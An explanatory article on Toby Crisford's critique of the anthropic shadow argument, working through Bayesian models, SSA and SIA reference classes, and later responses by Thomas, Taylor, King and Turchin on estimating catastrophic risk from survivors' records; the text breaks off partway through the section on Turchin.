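# Toby Crisford's critique of the anthropic shadow argument

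## The argument that survival hides past catastrophes

Scientists usually estimate how likely a rare natural disaster is by first counting how often it has happened before. They can count asteroid impacts from craters and giant volcanic eruptions from layers of ash. This method is harder to apply to disasters severe enough to end human life, or to prevent it from ever evolving, because nobody would exist afterwards to count them. Survivors would find no such disasters in their past whether the disasters were very rare or were common and the survivors had been lucky. It is therefore unclear how to estimate the risk of these disasters from the record.

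On one view, the record of past catastrophes makes the world look safer than it is, so estimates of catastrophic risk should be corrected upward. This claimed underestimate is usually called the anthropic shadow, where "anthropic" refers to the conditions that observers need in order to exist. The topic page *Anthropic shadow* on the Effective Altruism (EA) Forum, the discussion site of a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, attributes the bias to estimates that implicitly take the existence of human observers for granted. The anthropic shadow is an example of an observation selection effect, a distortion in evidence that arises because some outcomes leave nobody to observe them.

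Toby Crisford, a data scientist who writes on that forum, thinks the correction is a mistake. He first raised his doubts there in 2019, in a question titled *What is the reasoning behind the anthropic shadow effect*. In *Against Anthropic Shadow*, Crisford (2022) argued that a plain count of past catastrophes is probably good enough. He marked the post "Extremely uncertain" and warned that he might well be missing something, given how many smart people accept the anthropic shadow argument.

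### The 2010 model

The standard form of the argument appears in *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010), published in the journal *Risk Analysis*. Ćirković had worked out its core three years earlier, in a dispute about life on other planets. Supporters of the "rare Earth" hypothesis held that Earth had suffered enough catastrophe to clear the ground for new kinds of animal but too little to wipe everything out, and that few other planets would be so fortunate. For example, the object that struck Earth 65 million years ago was 10 to 20 kilometres across, and humans would not have evolved if it had been much smaller or much larger. In *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem*, Ćirković (2007) replied that observers always look back on a past compatible with their own existence, so Earth's past is a poor guide to how violent the history of a typical planet is.

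To show how large the effect could be, he used a toy model, which the 2010 paper repeats. Take one stretch of past time in which a single catastrophe either happens or does not. Its probability is P. If it happens, observers survive it with probability Q, and if it does not happen, the model assumes that observers exist for certain. Write B₂ for the event that the catastrophe happened and E for the fact that observers exist today. How probable is it that observers will find the catastrophe in their past? Bayes's formula, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives

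P(B₂ | E) = PQ / (1 − P + PQ).

The numerator is the probability that the catastrophe occurs and observers survive it (PQ). The denominator is the total probability that observers exist, which is the probability that no catastrophe occurs (1 − P) plus PQ.

Ćirković and colleagues set P at 0.5 and Q at 0.1. Their example is an eruption like that of Toba, in Sumatra, about 74,000 years ago, with an even chance of one such event per million years of human evolution. Out of a thousand planets with these odds, 500 have no eruption, and all 500 still have observers. The other 500 have the eruption, and observers survive on 50 of them. Of the 550 planets that still have observers, 50 have an eruption in their geological record, which is one in eleven, or about 9%. The true probability is 50%, so they conclude that it is 5.5 times what the survivors would estimate.

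They call this ratio, which equals (1 − P + PQ)/Q, the overconfidence parameter, η. The argument worried people who study extinction because η is larger for rarer and deadlier catastrophes. With Q fixed at 0.1, η is 1.9 for a catastrophe with a 90% chance of happening and about 9.9 for one with a 1% chance. With P fixed at 0.5, lowering Q from 0.1 to 0.01 raises η from 5.5 to 50.5. As Q approaches zero, η grows without limit. They conclude that for an event nobody could survive, we should have no confidence at all in a probability drawn from history.

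Ćirković explains the result through an asymmetry between past and future. A civilisation may be hit by an enormous catastrophe in the future, but it cannot find traces of one in its recent past because it would not have survived.

One catastrophe in one period is obviously too simple, and the 2010 paper sketches an extension. There are now N occasions on which a disaster could occur. Each time it occurs with probability α, and each disaster is lethal with probability β. The probability that observers exist and find exactly k disasters behind them is then

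C(N, k) αᵏ (1 − α)ᴺ⁻ᵏ (1 − β)ᵏ,

where C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the N occasions went badly. The last factor does the selecting, because all k disasters must have been of the survivable sort. If the record is empty (k = 0), that factor disappears and the record carries no information about how lethal a disaster would be. With more disasters in the record, very high lethality becomes hard to believe, since observers would hardly have come through several of them. The authors suggest simulating large numbers of worlds for each pair of α and β, and they expect the survivors' histories to be a strongly biased sample.

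### Which hazards it covers

Ćirković and colleagues criticize a common practice in risk analysis, in which geologists and astronomers estimate the distribution of past events from the traces they can find, then project it forward. They separate this empirical distribution from the underlying one that events actually follow. For impacts, the empirical distribution comes from craters and shocked glass, and the underlying one from the asteroids and comets whose orbits cross Earth's. For supervolcanoes, the empirical distribution comes from old calderas and ash, and the underlying one from the hot spots that feed eruptions. Only the underlying distribution can properly forecast the future. They argue that our position as survivors skews the empirical one, in addition to ordinary losses such as erosion.

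"Anthropic Shadow" presents the skew as a boundary on a chart of severity against time. Very severe events can appear in the record only if they are old enough for life to have recovered and observers to have evolved since. If an object 100 kilometres wide had struck in the last million years, nobody would be here to date its crater, so the absence of such a crater does not show that such objects are vanishingly rare. The term "anthropic shadow" originally referred to this hidden region of the chart. The paper plots known craters by size and age, and the corner for large, recent impacts is empty apart from the crater of 65 million years ago. It offers this as a possible illustration of the effect. The plot can't show that the effect is real, because large recent craters would also be missing if large impacts were simply rare.

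A hazard falls under the argument if it could have destroyed our species or its ancestors, if its frequency is sufficiently uncertain, and if the estimate of that frequency rests largely on Earth's own record. The paper's list is:

- asteroid and comet impacts
- supervolcanic eruptions
- supernovae and gamma-ray bursts, which are violent explosions of or between stars
- exceptionally strong solar flares

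The third condition matters because evidence from elsewhere weakens the bias. Astronomers can count supernovae in other galaxies, where an explosion does not endanger observers on Earth. They can also use what they know of the Sun's neighbourhood to estimate how often a star or black hole passes close enough to wreck a planetary system. The Moon keeps its craters far better than Earth does, but researchers cannot yet date enough of them precisely, and most of the large ones come from an unusual bombardment around four billion years ago. Supervolcanoes are the paper's best example of a purely terrestrial hazard. The paper cites the hypothesis, which Ćirković had described as speculative in 2007, that Toba cut the human population to about 1,000.

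The limiting case, with Q equal to zero, is vacuum decay, a hypothetical collapse of empty space into a lower-energy state that would spread outwards and destroy everything it reached. Some people feared that particle accelerators might set it off. The physicists Piet Hut and Martin Rees answered in 1983 that cosmic rays with energies well above those of any accelerator have been striking Earth and the Moon for about 4.5 billion years, and both are still here. Ćirković and colleagues reject this reassurance because every observer will find their own planet intact, however frequent vacuum decay may be. They argue that the 2008 safety study for the Large Hadron Collider makes the same error.

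They do accept a different reassurance, from Tegmark and Bostrom's *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* (2005). Tegmark and Bostrom reasoned that if cosmic catastrophes often sterilised planets, almost all civilisations would arise much earlier than ours did. From Earth's rather late formation, they derived an upper limit of less than one such event in a billion years, without relying on Earth's survival. The worry also applied to estimates for our own species. In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (2019), Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall wanted to infer a maximum natural extinction rate from how long humans have lasted. They had to consider the objection that a long track record might reflect lucky ancestors, since a species that needs a long time to develop science could never observe a short track record.

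The 2010 paper includes nuclear war and artificial intelligence among the risks that humans create for themselves. It concentrates on natural hazards, though, and says that deep history generally provides little statistical information about man-made ones.

### Crisford's two steps

Crisford restates the argument for a planet where catastrophes arrive at random, at an average rate of λ per million years, so more than one can now strike in a period. Let q be the chance that observers survive any one catastrophe (the Q of the 2010 paper), and let k be the number of catastrophes observers find in their past. The naive estimate of λ, with no correction for the observers' survival, is then k per million years.

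The first step of the argument is that, for a fixed λ, the records of planets that still have observers after a million years will contain fewer than λ catastrophes on average. This is clearest when q is zero, because then every surviving planet has a record with no catastrophes, whatever the value of λ.

For a less extreme case, set λ at 1 and q at 0.1, and suppose that catastrophes strike independently of one another. Out of 10,000 planets, about 3,679 have no catastrophe, and all of these keep their observers. Another 3,679 have exactly one, and observers survive on about 368 of them. Roughly 1,839 have two, and observers survive on about 18. Hardly any observers survive three. The roughly 4,066 planets with survivors have an average of 0.1 catastrophes in their records, a tenth of the true rate. In this set-up, the survivors' average is always λ times q. The shortfall is tenfold here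 but 5.5-fold in the 2010 example, because the 2010 model allows at most one catastrophe per period. When P is very small, that model's overconfidence parameter also comes close to 1/Q, which is ten.

The second step applies this to us. We are necessarily observers, so we belong to the group whose records contain too few catastrophes. An estimate of λ based on our past catastrophes will therefore be too low, and we ought to raise it.

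Crisford calls the first step "certainly true". He disputes the second, arguing that having survived is itself evidence of a low λ and that this cancels the bias. The arithmetic of the thousand planets is therefore not in dispute. It starts from a known rate and works out what survivors will tend to find. An actual risk analyst has one record and tries to infer an unknown rate from it, and the dispute is over whether the bias carries over to that inference.

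### Reasoning from the record and from one's own existence

Bayesian updating is a way of reasoning from evidence back to an unknown. You start with a probability for each hypothesis, called its prior. You then work out how probable the evidence would be if that hypothesis were true, which is called the hypothesis's likelihood. Multiplying each prior by its likelihood, and rescaling so that the results add up to one, gives the new probabilities. Suppose a volcano has either a 10% or a 50% chance of erupting in any century, you think the two equally probable, and it erupts in the first century you watch. The likelihoods are 0.1 and 0.5, so your odds move to five to one in favour of the 50% chance, which is a probability of about 83%.

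A longer record of past events gives stronger evidence about how often they happen. Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, illustrates this with a coin of unknown bias that lands heads in 40% of flips. The likelihood is highest for a 40% chance of heads, and it falls away much more steeply after 400 flips than after 20. This is why counting past events works in ordinary cases. Only the relative sizes of the likelihoods matter, so evidence that is equally probable under every hypothesis leaves your beliefs unchanged, however surprising it is.

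It is less clear what to do when the evidence is your own existence, and philosophers have proposed competing rules. One is the Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA). Neal (2006), in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*, describes it as the rule that you should reason as if you had been chosen at random from all the observers in a suitable reference class. That class might contain every human who ever lives, every intelligent being in the universe, or only observers at the same stage of history as you. SSA does not specify which class to use, and the choice can change the answer completely.

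The Doomsday Argument is the best-known demonstration that the choice of reference class can change the conclusion. Suppose you are roughly the 100 billionth human to be born, and you think it equally probable that there will be 200 billion humans in total or 200 trillion. With all humans, past and future, as the reference class, a random draw is a thousand times more likely to land on your place in the birth order if the total is 200 billion, since there are a thousand times fewer places. You should therefore be about 99.9% sure of the smaller total, and expect humanity to end fairly soon. But if the reference class is only the people alive today, both hypotheses put the same number of people in it, so your place in the order no longer favours either and the argument fails. In *Papers by Nick Bostrom*, a list of his work with short summaries, Bostrom judges the Doomsday Argument inconclusive,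 "although not for any trivial reason".

The Self-Indication Assumption (SIA) takes your existence as evidence that there are many observers. *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare* gives an example of two possible universes, one with 10 human-like civilisations and the other with 10 billion. Other things being equal, SIA makes the second a billion times more probable. In the Doomsday case, it multiplies the odds for 200 trillion humans by a thousand before you consider your place in the birth order, and this exactly cancels the shift towards an early end. Many people still find SIA hard to accept because it makes an enormous or infinite universe close to certain before any astronomical observations.

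## Why Crisford says no correction is needed

Crisford's argument begins with catastrophes that kill nobody, so it doesn't need SSA or SIA at first. In *Against Anthropic Shadow*, he changes his set-up so that each catastrophe may permanently turn the sky from blue to green, but the inhabitants survive either way. Let q now be the chance that the sky stays blue through any one catastrophe. After a million years the sky is still blue, and the inhabitants want to estimate λ from the k catastrophes in their geological record.

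The inhabitants of a planet with a blue sky could copy the anthropic shadow argument almost word for word. They would argue that planets with blue skies have, on average, fewer than λ catastrophes in their past, so their own record probably contains too few and they should raise their estimate of λ. Crisford accepts the premise about averages, which is equally true of survivors. He rejects the conclusion because the colour of the sky adds nothing to what the inhabitants can already learn about λ from their record.

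### The cancellation

If catastrophes strike independently of one another, their number in a million years follows a Poisson distribution, the standard formula for counts of random events. The number that turn the sky green is also Poisson, with mean λ(1 − q), and the chance that there are none is

P(blue | λ) = e^(−λ(1−q)).

The catastrophes that leave the sky alone form a separate Poisson count with mean λq. On a planet with a blue sky, the probability of finding exactly k catastrophes is therefore

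P(k | blue, λ) = e^(−λq) (λq)ᵏ / k!.

The inhabitants have observed both the blue sky and the k catastrophes, so the likelihood they need is the product of the two:

P(blue and k | λ) = [e^(−λ) λᵏ / k!] × qᵏ.

The part in square brackets is the naive likelihood, which they would have used if they had never looked up. The extra factor, qᵏ, is the chance that k catastrophes all leave the sky blue. It doesn't contain λ, so it scales the likelihood of every rate by the same amount and leaves their beliefs about λ unchanged.

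To illustrate with numbers that are not Crisford's, suppose λ is either 0.5 or 2, the inhabitants think the two equally probable beforehand, q is 0.5, and the record contains one catastrophe.

| Evidence used | Likelihood if λ = 0.5 | Likelihood if λ = 2 | Resulting probability of the lower rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue sky alone | 0.779 | 0.368 | 67.9% |
| One catastrophe, taking the blue sky for granted | 0.195 | 0.368 | 34.6% |
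| Blue sky and one catastrophe | 0.152 | 0.135 | 52.8% |
| One catastrophe, ignoring the sky | 0.303 | 0.271 | 52.8% |

The shadow argument gives 34.6%. It correctly accounts for the sparse records on blue-sky planets, but leaves out that a blue sky is more probable when λ is low. When both are included, the inhabitants get 52.8%, the same as a plain count gives.

One commenter on the post objected that the two effects can't cancel perfectly, because then we could never know anything. Crisford replied that only the colour of the sky becomes redundant, and that the number of catastrophes is still as informative about the rate as before. The colour depends on the rate only through that number, so once you know the number, the colour adds no information about the rate.

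The cancellation depends on two conditions. In a footnote, Crisford limits his argument to catastrophes whose underlying rate we have no good reason to think has changed much. The inhabitants also need a complete record. If erosion had destroyed all of it, the blue sky would be their only evidence, and they should be 67.9% confident in the lower rate. If the record were partly eroded, the sky would still provide some evidence, but any correction for it would lower the estimate of λ, whereas the shadow argument raises it.

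### Treating existence as certain

The same formulas apply to a deadly catastrophe, with "observers survive" in place of "the sky stays blue". To restore the anthropic shadow, its defenders need a reason to ignore that our existence is more probable when λ is low. They might argue that nobody should be surprised to exist, since nobody could have observed their own absence. The probability that we exist would then count as 1 whatever λ is, and 34.6% would be the right answer.

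Crisford calls this "very weird" and uses Russian roulette to show why. You pick one of two guns at random. One fires 999 times in 1,000 and the other once in 1,000. You pull the trigger and survive. If your existence is never surprising, you have learned nothing about which gun you are holding. Crisford thinks you should be fairly confident that it is the safer one. Bayes's formula, applied in the ordinary way, gives that a probability of 99.9%.

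His other objection concerns fine-tuning, the observation that certain physical constants seem to have just the values that life requires. A popular explanation is that there are many universes with different constants, and we naturally find ourselves in one that allows life. If existence were never surprising, the constants would need no explanation, and fine-tuning would be no evidence for other universes. Crisford finds this too far-fetched. In *Observation Selection Theory Applied*, the last chapter of *Anthropic Bias*, Bostrom (2002) also treats fine-tuning as evidence, holding that it favours theories on which a universe with observers probably exists over theories on which it probably doesn't.

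Jonas Moss defended the idea in the comments by distinguishing a bird's-eye view, which includes every possible history, from a worm's-eye view, which includes only histories with a living observer. Observers who can't live under a green sky will never see one, so Moss argued that they should take the blue sky as given and use only the probability of the record under a blue sky. That calculation gives 34.6%. Crisford answered that this amounts to treating existence as certain. Moss disagreed, saying that you could have been dead, but while you are alive you have to condition on being alive.

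To support this, Moss imagined someone outside the universe who is promised a sample world and is shown only worlds with blue skies. That viewer clearly should take the blue sky for granted. Crisford thought our position was very different, especially if there is only one world, because the viewer is guaranteed a world to look at however high the catastrophe rate, whereas we had no guarantee of existing. Moss wasn't persuaded by the roulette case either, finding it quite natural that the survivor learns nothing, and warned against trusting intuition in probability. Moss suspected that fine-tuning might be different enough to need its own analysis.

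Crisford then tried an argument that doesn't depend on intuition, and later added it to the post. Suppose you must play a second round. If you learned nothing from surviving the first, you should be indifferent between keeping your gun and switching, so a trivial bribe would get you to switch. But an outside observer betting on who survives both rounds would strongly favour a player who keeps the same gun. That player survives about 50% of the time, which is roughly the chance of picking the safer gun at the start. A player who switches must face the dangerous gun once, and survives about 0.1% of the time.

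This persuaded Moss, who now saw the worm's-eye view as incoherent, because on that view you treat survival as certain when learning about the guns but not when deciding what to do next. Moss marked the original comment as no longer endorsed and said the problem strongly suggests taking the bird's-eye view, "or something else entirely". Moss was still somewhat uneasy about "pretending we could have observed non-existence", and attributed this to wanting to work with proper probabilities, which have to add up to one over the things you could actually observe.

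Crisford says the bet does not prove his approach correct, though it does show that the alternative leads to bad decisions. The roulette case also differs from the geological one, because the player is alive before the first shot and could plan for it, while humans did not exist when most of the catastrophes in Earth's record could have struck. A commenter on *Anthropically Blind*, a 2023 post on the discussion site LessWrong, similarly admitted that arguments based on advance planning technically don't cover dangers from before you were around.

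Crisford has a planetary version that avoids most of this difficulty, since nobody has to have planned anything in advance. In this version, there are two planets in our solar system, and we know that one suffers catastrophes at a much higher rate, but not which. We have to decide whether to stay on the planet where we evolved or move to the other. Suppose the rates are 0.5 and 2, as before, our record contains one catastrophe, and we were equally likely to have evolved on either planet. The shadow correction then gives only a 34.6% probability that our planet is the calmer one, which implies that we should move. But an outsider who looked at many species in this position would find 52.8% of them on the calmer planet, so those that moved would be worse off on average.

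### Many inhabited planets

A more promising defence replaces Moss's guaranteed viewer with a very large number of planets that have observers. Some of these planets will still have observers after a million years at almost any catastrophe rate. If your existence is only evidence that somebody exists, as the usual treatment of fine-tuning suggests, it no longer favours a low rate. Crisford thinks the assumption of many planets is reasonable, but he doubts the step from "somebody exists a million years in" to "I exist a million years in". That step requires a rule for which observer you might have been.

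Even under SSA, the rule that you reason as if you were randomly drawn from a reference class, one planet would not be enough to produce an anthropic shadow. Jessica Taylor (2023), in *Please Do Anthropics with Actual Math*, pointed out that SSA and SIA give different answers only when the possibilities that fit your evidence contain different numbers of observers. In the simple one-planet case she considered, they all contain the same number, and neither rule produces a shadow.

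With many planets, the probability under SSA that you find yourself a million years in with k catastrophes behind you is the number of observers in that position divided by the number of observers in the whole reference class. Following Crisford, suppose that every planet has the same constant population while it survives, and that all planets share the same unknown λ. Then the numerator, per planet, is the familiar likelihood of surviving with that record, which is 0.152 for λ = 0.5 and 0.135 for λ = 2.

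The denominator depends on how quickly observers die out. Fatal catastrophes strike at a rate of a = λ(1 − q), which is 0.25 or 1 per million years, so a share e^(−at) of planets still have observers after t million years. If the class is everyone alive at the million-year mark, the denominator is that share at t = 1. If the class is everyone who lives up to that mark, the denominator is the share summed over the first million years. For everyone who ever lives, it is the sum over all time, which equals the average lifetime of a planet's population, 1/a. Like the earlier figures, these are a worked illustration, not Crisford's.

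| Rule and reference class | Denominator | If λ = 0.5 | If λ = 2 | Probability of the lower rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSA, observers at the same time | e^(−a) | 0.779 | 0.368 | 34.6% |
| SSA, everyone up to that time | (1 − e^(−a))/a | 0.885 | 0.632 | 44.5% |
| SSA, everyone who ever lives | 1/a | 4 | 1 | 21.9% |
| SIA | none | – | – | 52.8% |

Only the reference class of observers living at the same time reproduces the shadow argument's figure. SIA gives more weight to hypotheses with more observers. As in the Doomsday case, this cancels the denominator and leaves the naive estimate, so under SIA there is no anthropic shadow, whatever the reference class.

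All three SSA figures are below 52.8%, though, so SSA raises the estimated danger whichever of the three classes you pick. Crisford thinks this increase comes from the Doomsday Argument rather than an anthropic shadow. The numerator already contains the chance of surviving, which cancels the bias in the record. The increase comes from the denominator, which is larger when planets last longer and so makes low rates less probable. At λ = 0.5 a planet's observers last four million years on average, so someone living at the one-million-year mark would be rather early. Crisford sums up the whole expression as "naive estimate of catastrophe frequency + Doomsday Argument". Even the class of observers living at the same time fits his description. On a single planet your contemporaries are equally numerous however long the future is, but across many planets there are more of them if the rate is low.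 I think the arithmetic leaves little doubt that he is right about where the effect comes from, but a convinced user of SSA should still raise the estimate.

The effect also tends to be small. Lukas Finnveden worked through a simple case in a 2024 discussion of Thomas's paper, which makes the same cancellation argument. In this case, the extinction risk per period is initially equally likely to be 50% or 10%. For an observer who has survived one period, the probability of the higher risk is about 36% under SIA. Under SSA, it is the same if there is one planet and about 39% if there are two. Another commenter, Trammell, replied that the extra three points come from the Doomsday Argument, and Finnveden found this convincing.

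Finnveden also noticed that the effect disappears if the rate varies from planet to planet. Suppose that half of all planets have λ = 0.5 and half have λ = 2, and you want to know which kind you live on. The total number of observers is the same whichever kind it is, so the denominator cancels and every class in the table gives 52.8%. This matters for real hazards because the rate of supervolcanic eruptions presumably depends a good deal on the planet, while the rate of vacuum decay would be a law of nature that all planets share.

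### Whether the narrow class is defensible

Crisford's final objection is that a respectable argument shouldn't depend so heavily on the choice of reference class. He takes this standard from Bostrom, who co-wrote the 2010 paper. In *Observation Selection Theory Applied*, Bostrom compares choosing a class to choosing a prior. Reasonable people may differ, but a scientific conclusion should hold for any reasonable choice. For example, nearly any class supports the conclusion that we are not "freak observers", minds produced by random fluctuations of matter. The Doomsday Argument does much worse, because it works only if your class includes distant descendants whose minds may be very unlike yours.

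Crisford thinks the anthropic shadow argument fails for the same reason as the Doomsday Argument, even though it needs an unusually exclusive reference class and the Doomsday Argument needs an inclusive one. He adds that nobody has said what "the same time" would mean for observers on other planets. It could mean 4.5 billion years into the planet's development, 3.7 billion years into the development of life, or 100,000 years into the development of observers with language.

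Someone could have reasons for choosing a narrow class, and Bostrom himself gives some. In the preceding chapter, *Observation Selection Theory*, he describes people who wake in the dark, knowing that a coin toss decided whether one or two of them would exist, and who later see the colour of their own beards. He argues that those who have seen their beards may belong in a different class from those still in the dark, because they have different information about the coin. Separating observers in this way blocks the Doomsday Argument. He also suspects that the choice of class will always be partly subjective. A defender of the anthropic shadow could similarly say that observers whose planet has lasted a million years have different information about λ from those who lived earlier. Bostrom's test leaves others free to disagree with this defender, but it does not show that the defender is wrong.

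The number of catastrophes in your record is also information about λ. If differences in information justify separate classes, observers who have found one catastrophe should be in a different class from those who have found two. Everyone in your class would then have the same record as you at either rate, so you would learn nothing from it, and the probability of the lower rate would stay at 50%. Bostrom rejects classes this narrow because they would also prevent cosmologists from learning from their measurements. The defender therefore needs a reason to separate observers by date but not by record.

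Bostrom discusses a similar class, containing only observers who believe that their planet is about 4.5 billion years old. He sees no strong reason to exclude civilisations that took somewhat more or less time to evolve. Finnveden looked back at the 2010 paper and found no mention of reference classes. The blogger Scott Alexander was more sympathetic, and wrote in the same 2024 discussion that anthropic reasoning seems to require accepting odd reference classes. Trammell answered that nobody appears to have argued for the principle the shadow depends on, and guessed that most people who thought it through would find it significantly weirder than either SSA or SIA.

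## Reception, later work and what it means for nuclear and AI risk

*Against Anthropic Shadow* won one of seven second prizes, worth $5,000 each, in the 2022 EA Criticism and Red Teaming Contest, which rewarded finding errors in effective altruism's ideas and organisations. The contest had 341 submissions and 31 winning entries. The judges liked how Crisford worked through the reasoning step by step, and said they would love to be able to discard an unnecessary concept. They also thought the anthropic shadow had always been a niche idea, and suspected it had little effect on anyone's priorities. The prize is only weak evidence that Crisford is right, because not every judge read every winning entry and the judges disagreed about some of the winners.

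The post then attracted little attention for two years. When the subject came up again on the forum in September 2024, one reader called the post excellent and could not believe it had only 28 karma, the forum's tally of votes.

### Thomas's version of the argument

*Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* revived the subject. In it, Thomas, a philosopher at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, argues that the shadow is essentially irrelevant to estimating risks. Thomas starts from the principle that your beliefs should depend on the evidence you have, not on whether you could easily have had different evidence. Although we could not have discovered that life on Earth ended long ago, our discovery that it didn't should still make us think that such catastrophes are rare.

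Thomas suspects that people resist this because of a misleading analogy. If you fish with a net that has six-inch holes, catching only large fish tells you almost nothing about whether the pond has small ones, because the size of the holes normally has nothing to do with what lives there. But if someone had designed the net to catch every fish in the pond, the large holes would be good evidence that it has no small fish. Survival is like the second net, since we are less likely to be here if catastrophes are common.

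Crisford compared observers who might have died with observers who might have seen a green sky. Thomas adds a more direct comparison. Jack lives on Earth, where any of a long series of supervolcanic eruptions could have ended life. Jill lives on Mars, where nobody was ever in danger, and she has studied Earth's geology. Only Jill could have found that an eruption had killed everyone on Earth. If the anthropic shadow were real, Jack should estimate a higher eruption rate than Jill does from the same geological evidence.

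Suppose Jack and Jill tell each other everything they know. Both now know the full history of both planets and that Jack and Jill exist. The one relevant thing that Jack knows and Jill doesn't is "I am Jack". Whatever the eruption rate, their shared evidence leaves exactly two people he could be, so learning which one he is can't tell him anything about the rate. Jack should therefore agree with Jill, who can estimate the rate by counting eruptions, as she would count heads to test a coin.

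This argument shows that Jack and Jill should agree without choosing between SSA and SIA. But to show that Jill should trust a plain count, it has to assume that you should match your beliefs to the known chances in ordinary situations, even when the outcome affects how many people will ever live. Thomas expects this assumption to be controversial. Someone could instead start by imagining that they don't know who they are. Learning who they are would then favour worlds with fewer people, as in the Doomsday Argument. Worlds with fatal eruptions have fewer people, so this reasoning raises the estimated eruption rate.

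That is the closest Thomas comes to allowing an anthropic shadow. But it raises the estimate for both Jack and Jill, even though Jill was never in danger. Thomas rejects it anyway, arguing that ordinary reasoning about chances shouldn't depend on how many people a coin flip eventually creates.

The record can also be too low in an ordinary way. If every eruption is fatal, Jack will find none, and the true rate cannot be less than zero. The same is true of the chance of heads for a coin that has landed tails a thousand times in a row. Trammell uses the example of rain. If it has never rained where you live, you shouldn't put the chance of rain at exactly zero, but you should lower it as the dry spell goes on.

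Thomas also explains why the factor of 5.5 in the 2010 paper is wrong. Suppose that Earth's record covers 11 generations and contains one eruption, that a tenth of eruptions are survivable, and that the chance of an eruption per generation is either 1/2 or 1/11. Among planets that survive, this record is about 3.9 times as probable if the chance is 1/2, which is the effect Ćirković and colleagues noticed. However, a planet is about 281 times as likely to survive all 11 generations if the chance is 1/11. Combining the two factors favours 1/11 by about 72 to 1, as it would if nobody had been at risk. Thomas calls the mistake a form of base-rate neglect, like interpreting a medical test result without considering how common the disease is.

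Thomas applies the same diagnosis to two studies that tried to correct for the shadow. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall had found that 200,000 years of human survival favors an annual extinction risk of one in 100 million over a risk of 7 in 100,000 by a factor of about a million. They worried that our ancestors might just have been lucky. Thomas replies that surviving long enough to produce people who can study the past is itself evidence of a low risk, and that including it restores the factor of a million. For vacuum decay, Tegmark and Bostrom used Earth's late formation to set a limit of once in 2.5 billion years, with 95% confidence. Thomas uses survival directly and gets a more reassuring limit of once in 4.5 billion years.

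Thomas's paper came out as a working paper, and does not seem to have appeared in a journal since.

### Who changed their minds

Crisford commented the day after Eli Rose shared Thomas's paper on the forum. He hadn't yet digested all of it, but said its summary was "precisely the claim I was trying to argue for", worked out in much more detail. He also thought he might have been wrong to spend so much of his own post on the possibility of many inhabited planets, since this distracted from the important flaw in the original argument.

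Thomas, rather than Crisford, persuaded several readers to change their minds. Rose was more than 80% confident of eventually agreeing with the whole paper, and called this a significant update. Trammell, who hadn't known about Crisford's post, called it "a real update for me" and expressed some relief.

Will Howard initially objected to the critique, imagining a player who repeatedly draws balls from a jar, putting each one back, and who loses if a red one comes out. After many rounds, the game master offers a choice between one more draw and a fixed 10% chance of losing. Every player who gets this far has seen only safe draws and will think the jar is safe, however dangerous it is. Howard thought this was a predictable mistake that players should correct for. After an exchange with Finnveden, Howard simulated the game and found that players did best by treating their draws as ordinary evidence,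 because most of those who get to choose have safe jars. For example, if half of the jars have 1% red balls and half have 20%, then 98.6% of those still playing after 20 draws have the safer kind, and one more draw would eliminate only about 1.3% of the remaining players. Howard withdrew the objection, though without having proved that there were no exceptions.

Owen Cotton-Barratt found Crisford's post helpful but not conclusive. He had always found the anthropic shadow fishy, and Crisford had shown him a possible reason to doubt it, but the question still felt "gnarly". He wanted an account of why there seem to be good arguments on both sides, and thought that Thomas was the first to provide one. Another commenter, Habryka, found the earlier posts by Crisford and Jessica Taylor a lot clearer than Thomas's academic paper, particularly because they state their assumptions about anthropic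 reasoning.

More recent work addresses parts of the dispute without settling it. Burock (2025), in *The Anthropocentric Bias of Anthropic Reasoning*, argues that this kind of selection reasoning applies to anything a selection process might have filtered, not only observers. This is close to what Crisford showed with the colour of the sky. *Does the Actuality of Life Favor Many Actual Histories?* (2026), which is about the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, rejects the idea that our existence is unsurprising because we could not have observed a lifeless world. *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* (2026) still treats the choice of reference class as an unsolved problem, so Crisford's one loophole remains open to anyone willing to defend a sufficiently unusual class.

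### Taylor and King

Two posts on LessWrong in 2023 reached Crisford's conclusion in other ways. In *Please Do Anthropics with Actual Math*, Taylor imagines a cold war with either a 99% or a 10% chance of causing extinction, each equally likely at first. A billion people live before the cold war and, if the world survives, another billion live after it. If you find yourself living after it, the odds are 90 to 1 that the risk was low, because survival had a 90% chance in that case and a 1% chance in the other. SSA and SIA agree on this. They differ only before you know when you live, when SIA puts the probability of the high risk at 43.6% instead of 50%.

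Taylor assumes there is only one inhabited world, and says that adding more would move the answer towards SIA's. This is right if some worlds are dangerous and others are safe, but not if they all share one unknown risk. In that case, Crisford and Finnveden found that SSA gives a somewhat higher estimate.

*Anthropically Blind*, by Christopher King, argues that people who believe in the anthropic shadow would, by their own standards, plan not to use it. In King's example, a coin either always lands on zero or is fair, and you think the two equally probable. If it ever lands on one, you die. Before each flip you state the probability of a one, and the more accurate you are, the more cookies your friend gets, whether or not you live. After seven zeros, someone who thinks that survival is uninformative will still say 25%. But if you had to choose all your answers before the game, the best answer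 for the eighth flip would be 1 in 258, which is also what ordinary updating gives.

King also discusses runs of strange luck, such as a particle accelerator that keeps breaking down just before anyone can switch it on. Proponents of the anthropic shadow argument might infer that the machine would destroy the world and that our luck could end at any time. King answers that such a run, if it were evidence of anything, would be evidence that something is protecting us, and we would have no particular reason to expect that protection to stop.

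Taylor's approach covers dangers from before you were born, which King's, strictly speaking, doesn't, but it depends on accepting SSA or SIA. The agreement between arguments with such different assumptions is reassuring for Crisford.

### Turchin's overinflated balloon

Alexey Turchin and two anonymous co-authors defended the anthropic shadow in *A Pin and a Balloon* (2022), three months after Crisford's post. They concede that the shadow makes little difference to how long Earth would remain habitable if we left it alone. But they worry that because we have survived, we may underestimate how fragile our conditions are, just as a balloon that should have burst long ago might look fine until somebody touches it.

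Their toy example is a natural nuclear reactor in the Earth's core, which explodes at random with a half-life of 100 million years and sterilises the planet. Earth has lasted 4.5 billion years, or 45 half-lives, which had a chance of about 1 in 35 trillion. The survivors can still expect about another 100 million years. But if they sent a probe to the core, it might set off the explosion at once.

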